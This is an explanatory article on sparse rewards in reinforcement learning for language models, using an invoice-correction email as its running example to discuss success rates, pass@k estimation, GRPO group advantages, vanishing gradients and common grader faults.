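# Sparse reward in text generation: training a language model when almost every output scores zero

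## What a sparse reward is, and the example of writing an email

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system tries something and receives a score, called the reward, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A reward is sparse when it is the same, usually zero, for almost everything the system might try. In an essay on reward engineering that appeared on the AI Alignment Forum in January 2019, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano used the example of writing an email. Almost every string of characters a machine could produce is nonsense, and all of these strings are equally terrible as emails.

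Trial and error depends on comparisons. If one draft scores 3 and another scores 5, the training procedure can adjust the system to favor the better draft. If ten thousand drafts all score 0, the procedure has no basis for favoring any of them, even if one was perfect except for a single wrong figure.

Sparse rewards are still common because they tend to be accurate. Booth, Knox and colleagues observe in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that a reward which exactly matches the true measure of success at a task is often sparse, with 1 for success and 0 for anything else. A binary reward like this is hard to learn from, so practitioners often replace it with another.

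### The invoice email

A supplier delivered 40 office chairs at $85 each and billed for 44. The customer wants to train a language model to write the email asking for a correction. The prompt, the text the model receives before it starts writing, contains all the facts: names, dates, reference numbers, quantities and prices. It also states ten requirements.

1. The subject line contains the invoice number.
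2. The greeting uses the name of the supplier's accounts clerk.
3. The email gives the date of the invoice.
4. It gives the purchase order number.
5. It gives the quantity billed, 44.
6. It gives the quantity delivered, 40.
7. It gives the correct total, $3,400.
8. It asks for a corrected invoice by the deadline in the prompt.
9. It is no longer than 120 words.
10. It ends with the sender's name and telephone number.

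An email that meets all ten requirements gets a reward of 1, and every other output gets 0. An email that meets nine of them and leaves out the telephone number therefore gets the same score as a page of random letters.

An email could pass this check and still be rude, because a checklist captures only the intentions that somebody wrote down. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes the general problem as creating agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions. In the invoice task, the ten requirements are defined as the whole goal, so the difficulty of learning from a reward stays separate from the difficulty of choosing the right one.

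### How a language model learns from a score

A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict how a text continues. It writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every step the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. After "Please send us a corrected", the token "invoice" might get a high probability, "bill" a lower one and "giraffe" almost none. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until it draws a token that marks the end. Because each token is drawn at random, the same prompt can produce a different email each time.

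*An Overview of Environmental Features that Impact Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Catacora Ocana, Capobianco and Nardi, 2023) defines a policy as a mapping from situations to actions, usually with some randomness, that fully describes how an agent decides. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, treated as a probability distribution over all the outputs it might write for a given prompt. An attempt, which many papers call a rollout, is one complete output drawn from that distribution, such as one finished email in the invoice task. The base model is the model before reinforcement learning begins.

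Training changes the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its probabilities. The most important methods here are called policy gradient methods. They sample some attempts, score them, and adjust the parameters to make attempts with good scores more probable. They are easy to apply to almost any task that has a check, because they use only the score and don't require information about how the check works or which requirement an email failed. For the same reason, a score of 0 gives them very little information.

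A raw score is hard to interpret by itself, since a 1 means little if every attempt scored 1. Policy gradient methods therefore usually subtract a reference score, and the difference is the attempt's advantage. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used method for language models, the reference score is the average over a group of attempts at the same prompt. Suppose the model writes eight invoice emails and one passes. The average is one eighth. The email that passed is well above the average, so the update makes it more probable, while the seven failures are slightly below and become less probable. If all eight emails fail, the average is 0 and so is every advantage.

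### Delayed rewards and rare rewards

Papers often use "sparse" for two difficulties without distinguishing them. The first is delay, where the reward arrives only at the end of a long sequence of actions. The second is rarity, where nearly every output earns zero, regardless of when the score arrives.

The overview by Catacora Ocana and colleagues describes sparse rewards in two ways. Its introduction says an environment has sparse rewards if the reward is zero everywhere except in a few special states. A stricter definition later in the overview calls an environment sparse if an agent that picks every action with equal probability has next to no chance of seeing a reward. Go fits the introductory description, because no position before the end of the game carries any reward. It does not fit the stricter definition, because every game has a winner, so two players who move at random will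 both win many games. Go is hard to learn from its final result because the learner has to work out which of a couple of hundred moves deserve the credit.

A six-digit combination lock is the reverse case, because its reward is rare but not delayed. Each guess takes one action and the result is immediate, but only one guess in a million opens the lock.

Delay can make a reward rare, which helps explain why people use one word for both. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to make many correct moves in a row before scoring any points, and random play almost never gets that far. DQN, a learning system from 2015 that did very well at several other Atari games, never scored above zero in this one, even after 50 million frames of play. Catacora Ocana and colleagues call this kind of distance from the reward the most common source of sparsity, but they also describe a reward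 that is close by and exists for only a few moments, so an agent acting at random is very unlikely to catch it.

The invoice email has both problems, since the score arrives only after the last token and few emails get a nonzero score. In his essay, Christiano considers only an agent that takes a single action because, he argues, every difficulty in this case also arises when there are many actions, and long sequences add complications of their own. If we treat the whole email as one action, the model chooses once from a huge number of possible emails and gets one score immediately. This removes the delay and the question of which step earned the credit, but almost every possible email still scores 0.

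A better method of sharing credit among tokens would therefore not help when no email passes, because there is no credit to share. If an email did pass, such a method might attribute its success to the tokens "$3,400".

How rare a reward is also depends on the agent choosing the actions. The stricter definition assumes an agent that picks all actions with equal probability. For text, that would mean typing tokens at random, which produces the nonsense in Christiano's example. A base model has been trained on a great deal of human writing, so when the prompt asks for an email, it usually writes something recognisable as one. When it fails the invoice task, it has mostly written a sensible email with a missing reference number or a wrong total. The same checklist can therefore be a sparse reward for one model and an ordinary one for another. A leading model of late 2026 would probably pass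 the invoice check without further training, so the example makes most sense for a small or weak model. Stronger models meet the same difficulty at tasks that are as hard for them as the invoice email is for a weak one.

### Exploration when the only novelty is chance

In reinforcement learning, exploration means trying behaviour whose reward is still unknown. Designers of game-playing agents often add it deliberately, for instance by making the agent occasionally take a random action. The plain form of reinforcement learning for language models has no separate mechanism for it, and nobody shows the model a good email. New behaviour comes only from the random sampling of tokens, and the check scores whatever the model produces. If the model gives a certain perfect email a probability of one in a billion, that email will almost certainly not appear in a training run of a million attempts.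 To get any reward, the model would then have to produce some other email that passes the check.

Suppose the base model nearly always signs off with the sender's name but leaves out the telephone number, including it in only one attempt in fifty. Training needs this variation, but an email with the number is rewarded only if it also happens to meet the other nine requirements. If it gives the wrong total, it scores 0, just as it would without the number, so the update does not reinforce including the number.

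Catacora Ocana and colleagues describe the resulting problem in general terms. When every reward an agent receives is zero, its expected total reward looks the same whatever it does, so a training procedure that works by increasing expected reward has no signal to follow. Simple exploration strategies do not help, because when rewards do not differ they too end up choosing all actions with equal probability, which already had almost no chance of finding a reward.

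If every advantage is zero, the reward doesn't change the policy, so a language model keeps the habits of its base model unless some other part of the training objective changes them. This is far better than being stuck with random typing, since those habits already include grammar, greetings and sums of money. The need to preserve them also limits one obvious remedy, which is to sample tokens more randomly. A little more randomness produces more varied emails, but too much produces nonsense strings like Christiano's.

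The model can start learning once an email passes. That first passing email has a positive advantage in its group, so the update makes it and similar emails more probable, and the next success should take fewer attempts to find.

### Hints that fade

Christiano counts sparse reward among six problems that are fairly straightforward for the person designing the reward, though the remaining learning problem may be very hard. One solution is to make the reward easier to earn by adding small rewards for progress toward the large one. Christiano thinks the basic idea is important but would keep the true reward as the statement of the goal and treat partial credit as a hint to the learning algorithm. Training may follow the hint closely at first, then gradually reduce its weight until only the true reward counts. Demonstrations of successful behaviour are also hints in this sense.

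In the invoice task, partial credit could mean a tenth of a point for each requirement. A demonstration could be an invoice email written by an experienced clerk, and training the model to reproduce such emails, without any reward, is supervised fine-tuning. Whether a training aid gives a hint or changes the goal affects what the model finally does. A model that always meets nine of the ten requirements but never includes the telephone number scores 0.9 out of 1 under partial credit and 0 under the true reward. If the partial credit is never phased out, training can settle on this model even though it has never completed the task.

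Shah (2019) notes the same condition in a summary of Christiano's essay in *Alignment Newsletter #43*: the true reward must be the one in use by the end of training, whatever hints come earlier. The newsletter also describes two game-playing systems whose developers used different hints to get past the exploration problem. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota, relied partly on reward shaping, which means adding intermediate rewards. AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the strategy game StarCraft II, began by imitating records of human games, and so avoided the especially hard search that starts from random play. DeepMind kept some of this hint throughout training by including a term that held AlphaStar to human-like moves some of the time. Its developers reported that this made unlikely strategies much easier to discover than starting from self-play, in which an agent learns only from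 games against versions of itself.

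## How rare a successful email is, and how to measure it

The more often the base model's emails already pass the check, the less help training needs. If one email in ten passes, plain trial and error soon produces successes.

### Counting every possible email

To put numbers on Christiano's remark that almost all strings are nonsense, suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and writes an output of 100 tokens, roughly a short email. It has 50,000 choices for each token, so there are 50,000^100, or about 10^470, possible outputs.

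Now suppose that 20 of the 50,000 tokens are acceptable at every position. That number is too high in some places, since hardly anything but "400" can follow "$3," in the invoice email, and too low in others, such as the opening sentence. On this assumption, 20^100 (about 10^130) outputs would pass. That is only about 10^-340 of all possible outputs, so a program that picked tokens at random would almost certainly never find one.

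The figure of 20 is a guess, but we can check it using an old experiment. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon estimated the entropy of English, the average number of binary digits (bits) per letter that the most efficient code would need. He asked people to guess a text one letter at a time. In one passage of 102 characters, counting spaces, the guesser got 79 right on the first try. The easier a letter is to guess, the less information it carries. From tests in which the guesser knew the preceding 100 letters, Shannon estimated between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character, or about one bit.

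English averages about four characters per token, so 100 tokens are about 400 characters. At one bit per character, there are about 2^400, or 10^120, typical English texts of that length. Shannon's lower and upper bounds give 10^72 and 10^157, and the guess of 10^130 falls between them. Nearly all of these texts are about something other than 40 office chairs, so the true share of passing emails must be smaller than 10^-340.

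### What the model's own probabilities change

The count treats all outputs as equally likely, which is a poor description of a language model. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, point out that adding a chosen token to a text involves no chance, so all the randomness in an attempt comes from the model's token probabilities. The probability of an email is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the success rate, p, is the sum of these products over every email that passes. The success rate therefore depends on how much probability the model gives to passing emails, not on their share of all possible strings.

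If 20 tokens are still acceptable at each position, and the model gives them a combined probability of 99%, the chance that all 100 tokens are acceptable is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If the combined probability is 90%, the chance falls to about one in 38,000. Choosing tokens at random would give the acceptable ones a combined probability of 0.04%. Pretraining on human text therefore makes a successful email far more likely before reinforcement learning starts, but success can still be rare.

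For the invoice email, the ten requirements are easier to work with than error rates per token, because most odd word choices do no harm but one wrong digit makes the email fail.

### The ten requirements

Suppose the base model meets each requirement in half of its attempts, and that meeting one doesn't change its chance of meeting the others. Then p is (1/2)^10, which is 1/1024 or about 0.001. On average, the model would need about a thousand attempts to write one email that passes.

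A single requirement that the model rarely meets makes success much rarer. If the model gives the telephone number in only one attempt in fifty and meets each of the other nine requirements half the time, p drops to one in 25,600. Improvements also compound. Raising all ten rates from 50% to 60% makes success about six times as common, and at 90% each, about 35% of emails pass.

These figures depend on the requirements being independent. *Odds Law* (2026), a paper on the reliability of multi-step systems, gives limits that hold without this assumption. The chance of meeting every requirement, p, is at most the rate for the requirement the model meets least often, and at least 1 minus the sum of the failure rates. For ten requirements at 50% each, the failure rates add up to 5, so the lower limit is negative and p could be anything from 0 to 50%. For ten requirements at 95% each, p must lie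 between 50% and 95%, and independence gives 60%.

Correlation can change p a lot within these limits. Suppose the model copies the facts carefully in half its attempts and meets each requirement 90% of the time, while in the other half it writes a generic complaint and meets each one 10% of the time. Each requirement still has an overall rate of 50%, but p is now about 17%, because the careful attempts often meet every requirement. The word limit could have the opposite effect. If the model includes all the facts only when it writes 150 words, no email passes, even though each requirement looks achievable on its own.

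*When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) tests text generation with up to ten instructions at once, which is close to the invoice task. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models with one to twelve requirements per text and checked each requirement with a program. Failures were close to independent, with an average correlation of 0.067 between two requirements, where 0 means no association and 1 means they always fail together. The exceptions were requirements that depend on the same feature of the text. For instance, a model that wrote the wrong number of sentences failed every requirement that involved counting sentences. In the invoice email, a model that confuses the quantity billed with the quantity delivered may also get the total wrong.

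Vasileva's overall averages seem to contradict this. With eight requirements, models met each one about 41% of the time and all eight 5.7% of the time, but 0.41^8 is less than 0.1%. Much of the gap probably comes from averaging over models of very different ability and requirements of very different difficulty. Across the whole test, GPT-5.5 passed 64% of prompts in full and Kimi K2.6 only 7%, so the strong models can account for most of the full passes.

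*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports figures with a similar excess, from a test built from multi-turn conversations. Models met individual format requirements 33% to 40% of the time. If the requirements were independent, models would meet three together in at most about 6% of tasks, but they did so in 12.5%. A likely explanation is that failures cluster in the harder tasks, which raises the average over many tasks but doesn't affect the success rate on a single prompt. For the invoice email, only correlation between requirements within the model's attempts at that one prompt can make p differ from the estimate under independence.

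The rates that matter for training are those the model achieves with all ten requirements in the prompt, so it would also be a mistake to test each requirement in a separate prompt and multiply the results. In Vasileva's test, the average rate for a single requirement was 72% when it stood alone and fell by about 8% of its value with each requirement added, which comes to roughly 35% with ten. Many of her requirements were unusual, such as avoiding a letter throughout. The rate for requirements to include given words, which resemble most of the invoice checks, stayed much higher, at around 80%.

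### Measuring the success rate before training

The simplest way to estimate p is to sample n attempts from the base model, run the check on each, and divide the number of passes, c, by n. Researchers often also report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which equals 1 - (1 - p)^k. For a method that compares attempts in groups of eight, pass@8 is the probability that a group contains at least one success. If a group contains none, its rewards provide no signal for the update.

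For the invoice email, assuming independent requirements with equal rates, the figures are:

| Rate for each requirement | Success rate p | pass@8 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 12% |
| 60% | 0.6% | 5% | 54% |
| 70% | 2.8% | 20% | 97% |
| 80% | 11% | 60% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | 97% | over 99.9% |

A model at 50% would produce more than 99 all-fail groups in every 100, while a model at 90% would produce about three.

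To estimate pass@k, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, recommend sampling n attempts, where n is greater than k, and calculating what fraction of all possible selections of k attempts contain at least one success. If c of the n attempts succeed, the estimate is 1 - C(n - c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. They show that substituting c/n for p in the simpler formula, 1 - (1 - p)^k, gives a biased estimate. For example, if one of 128 sampled emails passes, half of all selections of 64 include it, so the recommended estimate of pass@64 is 50%, while the simpler formula gives 39%.

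Chen and colleagues tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, on 164 short programming problems. Its success rate was 0.9 on a problem that asked it to add one to every number in a list, and 0.005 on one that asked it to reverse a simple scrambling of letters. At a rate of 0.005, the chance of at least one success is 4% in eight attempts and 39% in a hundred.

The differences between problems affect how to average pass@k. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each. If every problem had a success rate of 28.8%, a hundred attempts would solve practically all of them, but Codex solved only 70.2% with a hundred. The rest had success rates too low for a hundred attempts to help reliably. Vasileva saw a similar shortfall when she gave three models five tries at each prompt. The share of prompts passed rose by at most 22 to 24 percentage points, less than half the gain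 she had calculated for independent tries. A mixture of easy and nearly impossible prompts would produce this result. For a training set of many different invoices, the safe procedure is to calculate pass@k for each prompt and then average the results.

The measurement should also use the same sampling settings as the training run, because the success rate can change with them. One such setting is temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more or less probable. For one of Chen and colleagues' smaller models, a temperature of 0.2 gave the best pass@1 and 0.8 gave the best pass@100.

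### What zero successes mean

Often no email passes, so the estimate c/n is zero even though success may still be possible. Surgeons have the same problem with complications that have not yet occurred in their patients. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a simple rule for them. After n cases without the event, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability p is about 3/n, provided n is above 30. This limit is the value of p at which n cases in a row without the event would occur only 5% of the time.

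For 128 failed emails, the limit is 3/128, or 2.3%. A model with the success rate of 1/1024 from the earlier calculation would fail 128 times in a row in 88% of such tests. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 failures. Even then, the true rate could be one in 5,000 or one in 10^30, because the rule gives only an upper limit. How much this difference matters depends on the size of the training run. With 50,000 attempts at the prompt, a rate of one in 5,000 gives about ten successes even if the model does not improve, while a rate of one in 10^30 gives none.

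The 2.3% limit applies to a single prompt only if all 128 attempts used that prompt. If the 128 failures come from 128 different invoices, the limit applies to the average success rate across invoices, and the model could still succeed often on a few of them.

Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) measured success rates on mathematics problems in *POPE*, a paper on a method that starts a model partway through a known solution. They gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, 32 attempts at each problem in DAPO-MATH-17K, a widely used training set, and it produced a correct answer to fewer than half of them. For each of the other problems, the 3/n rule puts an upper limit of about 9% on the success rate, so this result alone can't show which are out of reach and which need a few dozen more attempts.

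Qu and colleagues define a problem as hard for a given base model if its measured pass@k is close to zero for a sufficiently large k, which the researcher chooses, and as easy otherwise. For their hard set, they chose problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed in all 128 attempts. When they evaluated the same model on this set, its average success rate was 0.57% and its pass@16 was 7.4%. A problem with a success rate of 0.57% would produce 128 straight failures about half the time, so the filter is bound to let through some problems the model can sometimes solve. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the hard set, without hints, later raised the average success rate to 13.6%.

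### False alarms

A count of zero can also come from a mistake in the test, and several common mistakes are easier to fix than a sparse reward. Counting how many emails meet each requirement can help locate such a mistake. If 128 emails meet nine of the requirements at ordinary rates and never meet the tenth, the test for the tenth may be wrong, and reading a few of the emails can show whether it is before anyone attributes the zero to the model.

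The grader may be broken. For example, a program that searches for "$3400" will reject every email that gives the total as "$3,400". The quickest test is to write several correct emails by hand, plus some with a single error, and confirm that the correct ones pass and the others fail. A language model used as a grader needs the same test, because such graders differ in strictness. Xu and colleagues found that swapping one for another changed a model's score by 5 to 9 percentage points. The requirements may also conflict, in which case no email can pass. When Vasileva combined requirements at random, her software rejected about 32% of combinations of four and 98% of combinations of twelve as incompatible. Xu and colleagues guarded against both faults by giving a strong model up to eight attempts at each task and keeping the task only if at least one response met every requirement. The same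 test would work for the invoice email. A pass by a strong model proves that the task is possible and that the grader can recognise a success, but it doesn't show how likely the weaker model is to succeed.

An email may be correct but in a format the grader cannot read. Vasileva asked 15 models to put their answers between a pair of tags. Twelve did so at least 90% of the time, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did so only 47% of the time. When the tags were missing, she scored the whole response. A grader that required the tags would have given zero to more than half of Gemini's responses, whatever they contained.

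The prompt may omit something that the grader requires. If the invoice prompt doesn't give the deadline, the model can meet the eighth requirement only by guessing the date. This can easily happen when someone rewrites a prompt and leaves the grader unchanged. Xu and colleagues used a language model to work their requirements into natural-sounding conversations, then used a program to find and discard any task with a missing number or quoted phrase.

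Finally, the software may cut the attempt short, because training runs set a maximum length. An email of 120 words takes about 160 tokens, so a maximum of 100 would remove the end of a full-length email, including the telephone number, and the email would score 0. Models that reason before they answer need a much higher maximum. The two Qwen3.5 models that Xu and colleagues tested wrote more than 5,000 tokens per response on average with reasoning switched on, compared with about 700 without it. With reasoning, the larger model passed 38% of tasks, up from 22%. A limit of 2,000 tokens would probably have hidden most of that improvement.

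Qu and colleagues warn that, for this reason, short token limits make easy problems look hard. They found that training on such problems is often not difficult, because the model learns to shorten its reasoning until the answer fits. They therefore allowed up to 32,000 tokens per attempt when selecting their hard problems. Their figure for DAPO-MATH-17K comes from a limit of 16,000, so some of the problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed to solve may just have needed more tokens.

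## Why learning stalls when every attempt gets the same score

Suppose the grader works and the prompt is complete, but the base model passes the invoice check only about once in a thousand attempts. Most groups then contain no passing email, so the update has no success to reinforce. The low success rate also makes the ideal update tiny. Better sampling would not fix this, because the update would be tiny even if the software could score every possible email and calculate it exactly.

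### Why the gradient shrinks with the success rate

With a binary reward, the average reward per attempt is the success rate p, so the aim of training is to increase p. The gradient ∇p contains one number for each model parameter, which is the rate at which p rises as that parameter increases. An update changes each parameter in proportion to its number, so when all the numbers are close to zero, the model barely changes.

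Write π(y) for the probability that the model gives to a particular email y. The success rate is the sum of π(y) over every email that passes, so ∇p is the sum of ∇π(y) over the same emails. By a standard rule of calculus, ∇π(y) equals π(y) ∇log π(y). Therefore:

∇p = p × (the average of ∇log π(y) over passing emails)

This average weights each passing email in proportion to how often the model writes it. The vector ∇log π(y) points in the direction that raises the probability of y fastest in relative terms, for example from one in a billion to two in a billion. This vector can be large even for a very rare email, so the gradient is small because of the factor p. If the average stays the same size, the gradient at p = 0.001 is a hundredth of the gradient at p = 0.1.

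A training run can only estimate this gradient from the emails it samples. In the simplest method, which subtracts no reference score, a failed email contributes nothing and a passing email contributes the full ∇log π(y). *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) describes the case of a single correct answer, where the sampled gradient is zero with probability 1 - p. A small average gradient therefore means a long series of zero updates with an occasional large one.

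When passing emails are rare, training on failing ones helps much less than training on passing ones. The probabilities of all possible emails add up to 1, so when an update lowers the probability of one failing email, the others gain what it loses. If the model passes with probability p = 0.001, failing emails hold 99.9% of the probability, so nearly all of the gain goes to other failures. The average of ∇log π(y) over failing emails points in the opposite direction to the average over passing emails and is p/(1 - p) times as long, or about a thousandth.

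*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) proves a related limit for tasks with several types of outcome. As the probability of any one type approaches 1, the length of the gradient is at most a constant times the combined probability of the other types, so it shrinks to zero. This is harmless if the model always succeeds, because it has nothing left to learn, but a model that always fails has no gradient to learn from.

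### A model with one parameter

A very simple model shows how long the delay can be. Let a single parameter, θ, determine the success rate through the logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^-θ). The gradient of p is then p(1 - p). If θ moves at a speed equal to the gradient, p changes at the rate

dp/dt = p^2 (1 - p)^2

One factor of p(1 - p) comes from the small gradient. The other appears because a given change in θ has little effect on p when p is close to 0.

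Solving this equation gives the time needed to get from a starting rate p0 to a success rate of 0.5:

1/p0 - 1/(1 - p0) + 2 ln((1 - p0)/p0)

From p0 = 0.1 this takes about 13 units of time, and from p0 = 0.001 it takes about 1,013. For small starting rates the first term makes up most of the total, so halving the starting rate roughly doubles the time.

Most of the wait comes at the beginning. The one-parameter model needs about 905 units to raise its success rate from 0.001 to 0.01, another 95 to reach 0.1, and only 13 more to reach 0.5. A chart of the success rate would look flat for most of the run and then rise steeply, so a flat chart doesn't prove that the model is learning nothing. The one-parameter model treats a prompt in isolation, but a real language model shares its parameters across prompts, so practice on easy invoices may raise the success rate on hard ones.

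### What a group of attempts can show

GRPO learns from differences within a group, so it needs at least one pass and one failure. For a group of G independent attempts, the chance of a mixed group is

1 - (1 - p)^G - p^G

where the second term is the chance that every attempt fails and the third is the chance that every attempt passes. At p = 0.001 the third term is negligible, so the chance is practically the same as pass@G: the earlier 0.8% for groups of eight, and 6.2% for groups of 64. Larger groups do not make passing emails any cheaper. On average, a mixed group appears once in about 125 groups of eight or once in about 16 groups of 64, and either way the model writes about a thousand emails. Even much higher success rates leave many groups without a contrast. *Where Groups Split* (2026) works out the case of p = 0.05 and finds that about 66% of groups of eight are unanimous.

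GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how much they differ. Dividing by a small standard deviation makes a small advantage larger, but in an all-fail group every advantage is exactly zero and stays zero after the division. The standard deviation is also zero in such a group, so the usual formula, given in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026), adds a small constant to it to avoid dividing zero by zero.

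The division does help when a group contains a rare success. If one email in eight passes, its advantage is 0.875 before the division and about 2.65 after it. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with k passes in a group of G, the GRPO update equals

(√(k(G - k))/G) × (average of ∇log π over passes - average of ∇log π over failures)

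The first factor is the group's standard deviation. It is 0.33 for one pass in eight, 0.5 for an even split and 0 for a unanimous group. Without the division, the update would contain the square of this factor, which is 0.11 for one pass in eight. The division therefore makes the average update about three times as large at p = 0.001, but more than 99% of groups still contribute nothing.

Bay and Yearick simulated training on 6,000 prompts, each with its own one-parameter logistic policy like the one above. They took the starting success rates from real data on mathematics problems. After 150 steps with groups of eight, the quarter of prompts that started out hardest averaged a success rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it.

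The same data come from Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model that made 64 attempts at each of 215,608 problems in the Big-Math collection. From its success rates, Bay and Yearick calculated that every attempt would get the same score, whether right or wrong, in 44% of groups of eight attempts and 17% of groups of 64. The model solved 7.2% of the problems on every attempt and 4.0% on none.

Groups in which every attempt gets the same score can make up most of a training run. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, trained Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with four attempts per group. In one run, 55% of the 800 logged groups were all-fail and another 14.5% were all-pass. Across seven runs, training raised average accuracy only from 25.5% to 28.4%. With eight attempts per group, the same method reached 81.7%.

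Nie and colleagues also tried a fixed reference score of one half instead of the group's average. After rescaling, a pass has an advantage of +1 and a failure has -1, even if the whole group fails. With groups of four, accuracy rose to 73.8%. An all-fail group is therefore useless only to methods that compare its members with each other. However, the starting accuracy in these experiments looks low. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, measured 89.5% for a base model on 200 GSM8K problems, after fixing an evaluation that had cut answers short. Some of the improvement in Nie and colleagues' experiments may have come from learning to finish or format answers.

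A fixed reference score would help much less with the invoice email. Nie and colleagues prove that the average update from all-fail groups is proportional to ∇p, so it contains the same factor of p as before. At p = 0.001, each update would lower the probability of eight failing emails at full strength, but almost all of that probability would go to other failing emails.

### How much information a pass or a failure carries

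The same difficulty shows up if we measure information in bits. A pass/fail result carries at most one bit, the amount in the toss of a fair coin. The average amount is the entropy of the result:

-p log2(p) - (1 - p) log2(1 - p)

At p = 0.001, a result provides about 0.011 bits on average, so it takes about 88 results to get as much information as one provides at p = 0.5. A rare pass carries about 10 bits, but a failure carries only 0.0014 because it was almost certain to happen. A group of eight failures carries about 0.01 bits, none of which GRPO uses.

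*Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) compares several measures of how much a model can learn from a binary reward, including this entropy and the chance of a mixed group. All of them peak when half the attempts pass. This pass rate applies only to training conditions, and the goal is still a finished model that passes every time.

Most of the information about an invoice email is lost when the grader combines its ten results into one. If the base model meets each requirement half the time, independently of the others, ten separate results would carry ten bits per email, nearly 900 times as much as the single pass or failure. These bit counts are entropies, which are only upper limits on what the results can reveal about which emails pass, and a training method may use much less.

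### Graded rewards can stall too

A reward need not be binary to cause this problem. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a general result for any reward between -1 and 1. For a given prompt, let STD be the standard deviation of the reward over the outputs the model might write. Their Theorem 1 puts an upper limit on the gradient of the expected reward:

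length of the gradient ≤ 6 × L × γ × STD^(2/3)

Here L is the number of tokens in the output. The model calculates a raw number for each token in its vocabulary and converts these numbers into probabilities. γ is the greatest effect that a small change in the parameters can have on the raw numbers at any point in the text. For given values of L and γ, the gradient must approach zero as STD does. The average reward does not appear in the formula, so the gradient is zero whether the model's emails all score 0.5 or all score 0.

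The proof uses the fact that probabilities add up to 1, so making some outputs more likely makes others less likely. If every output earned the same reward, these changes would leave the expected reward unchanged, and the gradient would be zero. Razin and colleagues therefore divide the outputs into those whose rewards lie within a distance c of the average and those whose rewards lie farther away. Effects within the first group nearly cancel, leaving at most 2Lγc. Effects within the second group do not cancel in this way, but Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity falls far from its mean, caps the group's total probability at STD^2/c^2 and therefore its contribution at 4Lγ STD^2/c^2. Choosing c = STD^(2/3) makes the two limits add up to the one in the theorem.

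For a binary reward with success rate p, STD is √(p(1 - p)), and calculating the gradient directly is much more informative than using the theorem. When p falls from 0.5 to 0.001, a factor of 500, the theorem's limit falls by a factor of only about six. The theorem is more useful for graded rewards, where the gradient has no single success rate as a factor.

Razin and colleagues looked for prompts like this in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets. They used GPT-2 and T5-base, two small language models, and estimated the mean and standard deviation of the reward from ten outputs per prompt. Three datasets contained a considerable number of prompts with a low average reward and almost no variation:

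- NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories
- ToTTo, which asks for a one-sentence description of a table
- CommonGen, which asks for a sentence that uses given concepts

On NarrativeQA and ToTTo, the models often continued the input text instead of doing the task, so all their outputs earned similarly low rewards.

Reinforcement learning changed average reward less for prompts whose rewards initially varied little. On NarrativeQA, the correlation between the initial standard deviation of a prompt's reward and the later change in its average reward was 0.48 for reinforcement learning and 0.05 for supervised fine-tuning. Across the seven datasets, reinforcement learning also did worse relative to supervised fine-tuning on datasets with more of these low-variation prompts.

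On NarrativeQA, Razin and colleagues raised the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to 10, 100 and 1,000 times its default, and the average training reward fell from 0.10 to between 0.01 and 0.05. A higher learning rate magnifies the updates from all prompts, so those with tiny gradients still contribute little compared with the rest. Raising the temperature and adding a bonus for randomness did not improve the training reward either, but a short phase of supervised fine-tuning beforehand helped a great deal.

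### Tiny gradients without any sampling

Another possible explanation for the GRUE results is that the model never sampled a good output because a text model has so many possible outputs. To rule this out, Razin and colleagues ran experiments on classification tasks, where a model chooses from a short list of labels. They could calculate the gradient exactly from the reward for every label, so the model did not have to find the right answer by chance.

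The experiments used three combinations of model and data: a simple network for handwritten digits, a larger network for small photographs, and a small language model that rated the similarity of sentences. In the first stage of training, each example had several randomly chosen labels, and the model learned to divide its probability roughly equally among them. In the second stage, the correct label earned a reward of 1 and all the others earned -1. For some examples, the correct label was not one of the first-stage labels, so nearly all the labels the model was likely to choose earned -1.

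Reinforcement learning had no difficulty when the correct label was already among the likely ones. When it was not, the model failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable time, even with exact gradients. Supervised fine-tuning quickly reached the maximum reward in both cases. The experiments show that training can stall for reasons other than never sampling a success, but not how much each cause contributed to the trouble on GRUE.

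Razin and colleagues also proved that when a simple linear classifier starts with a wrong answer, the time reinforcement learning needs to correct it grows at least in proportion to 1/STD^2, while the time for supervised fine-tuning grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of 1/STD. The one-parameter model behaves the same way, since for a small starting rate p0, its waiting time is close to 1/p0 and STD^2 is proportional to p0.

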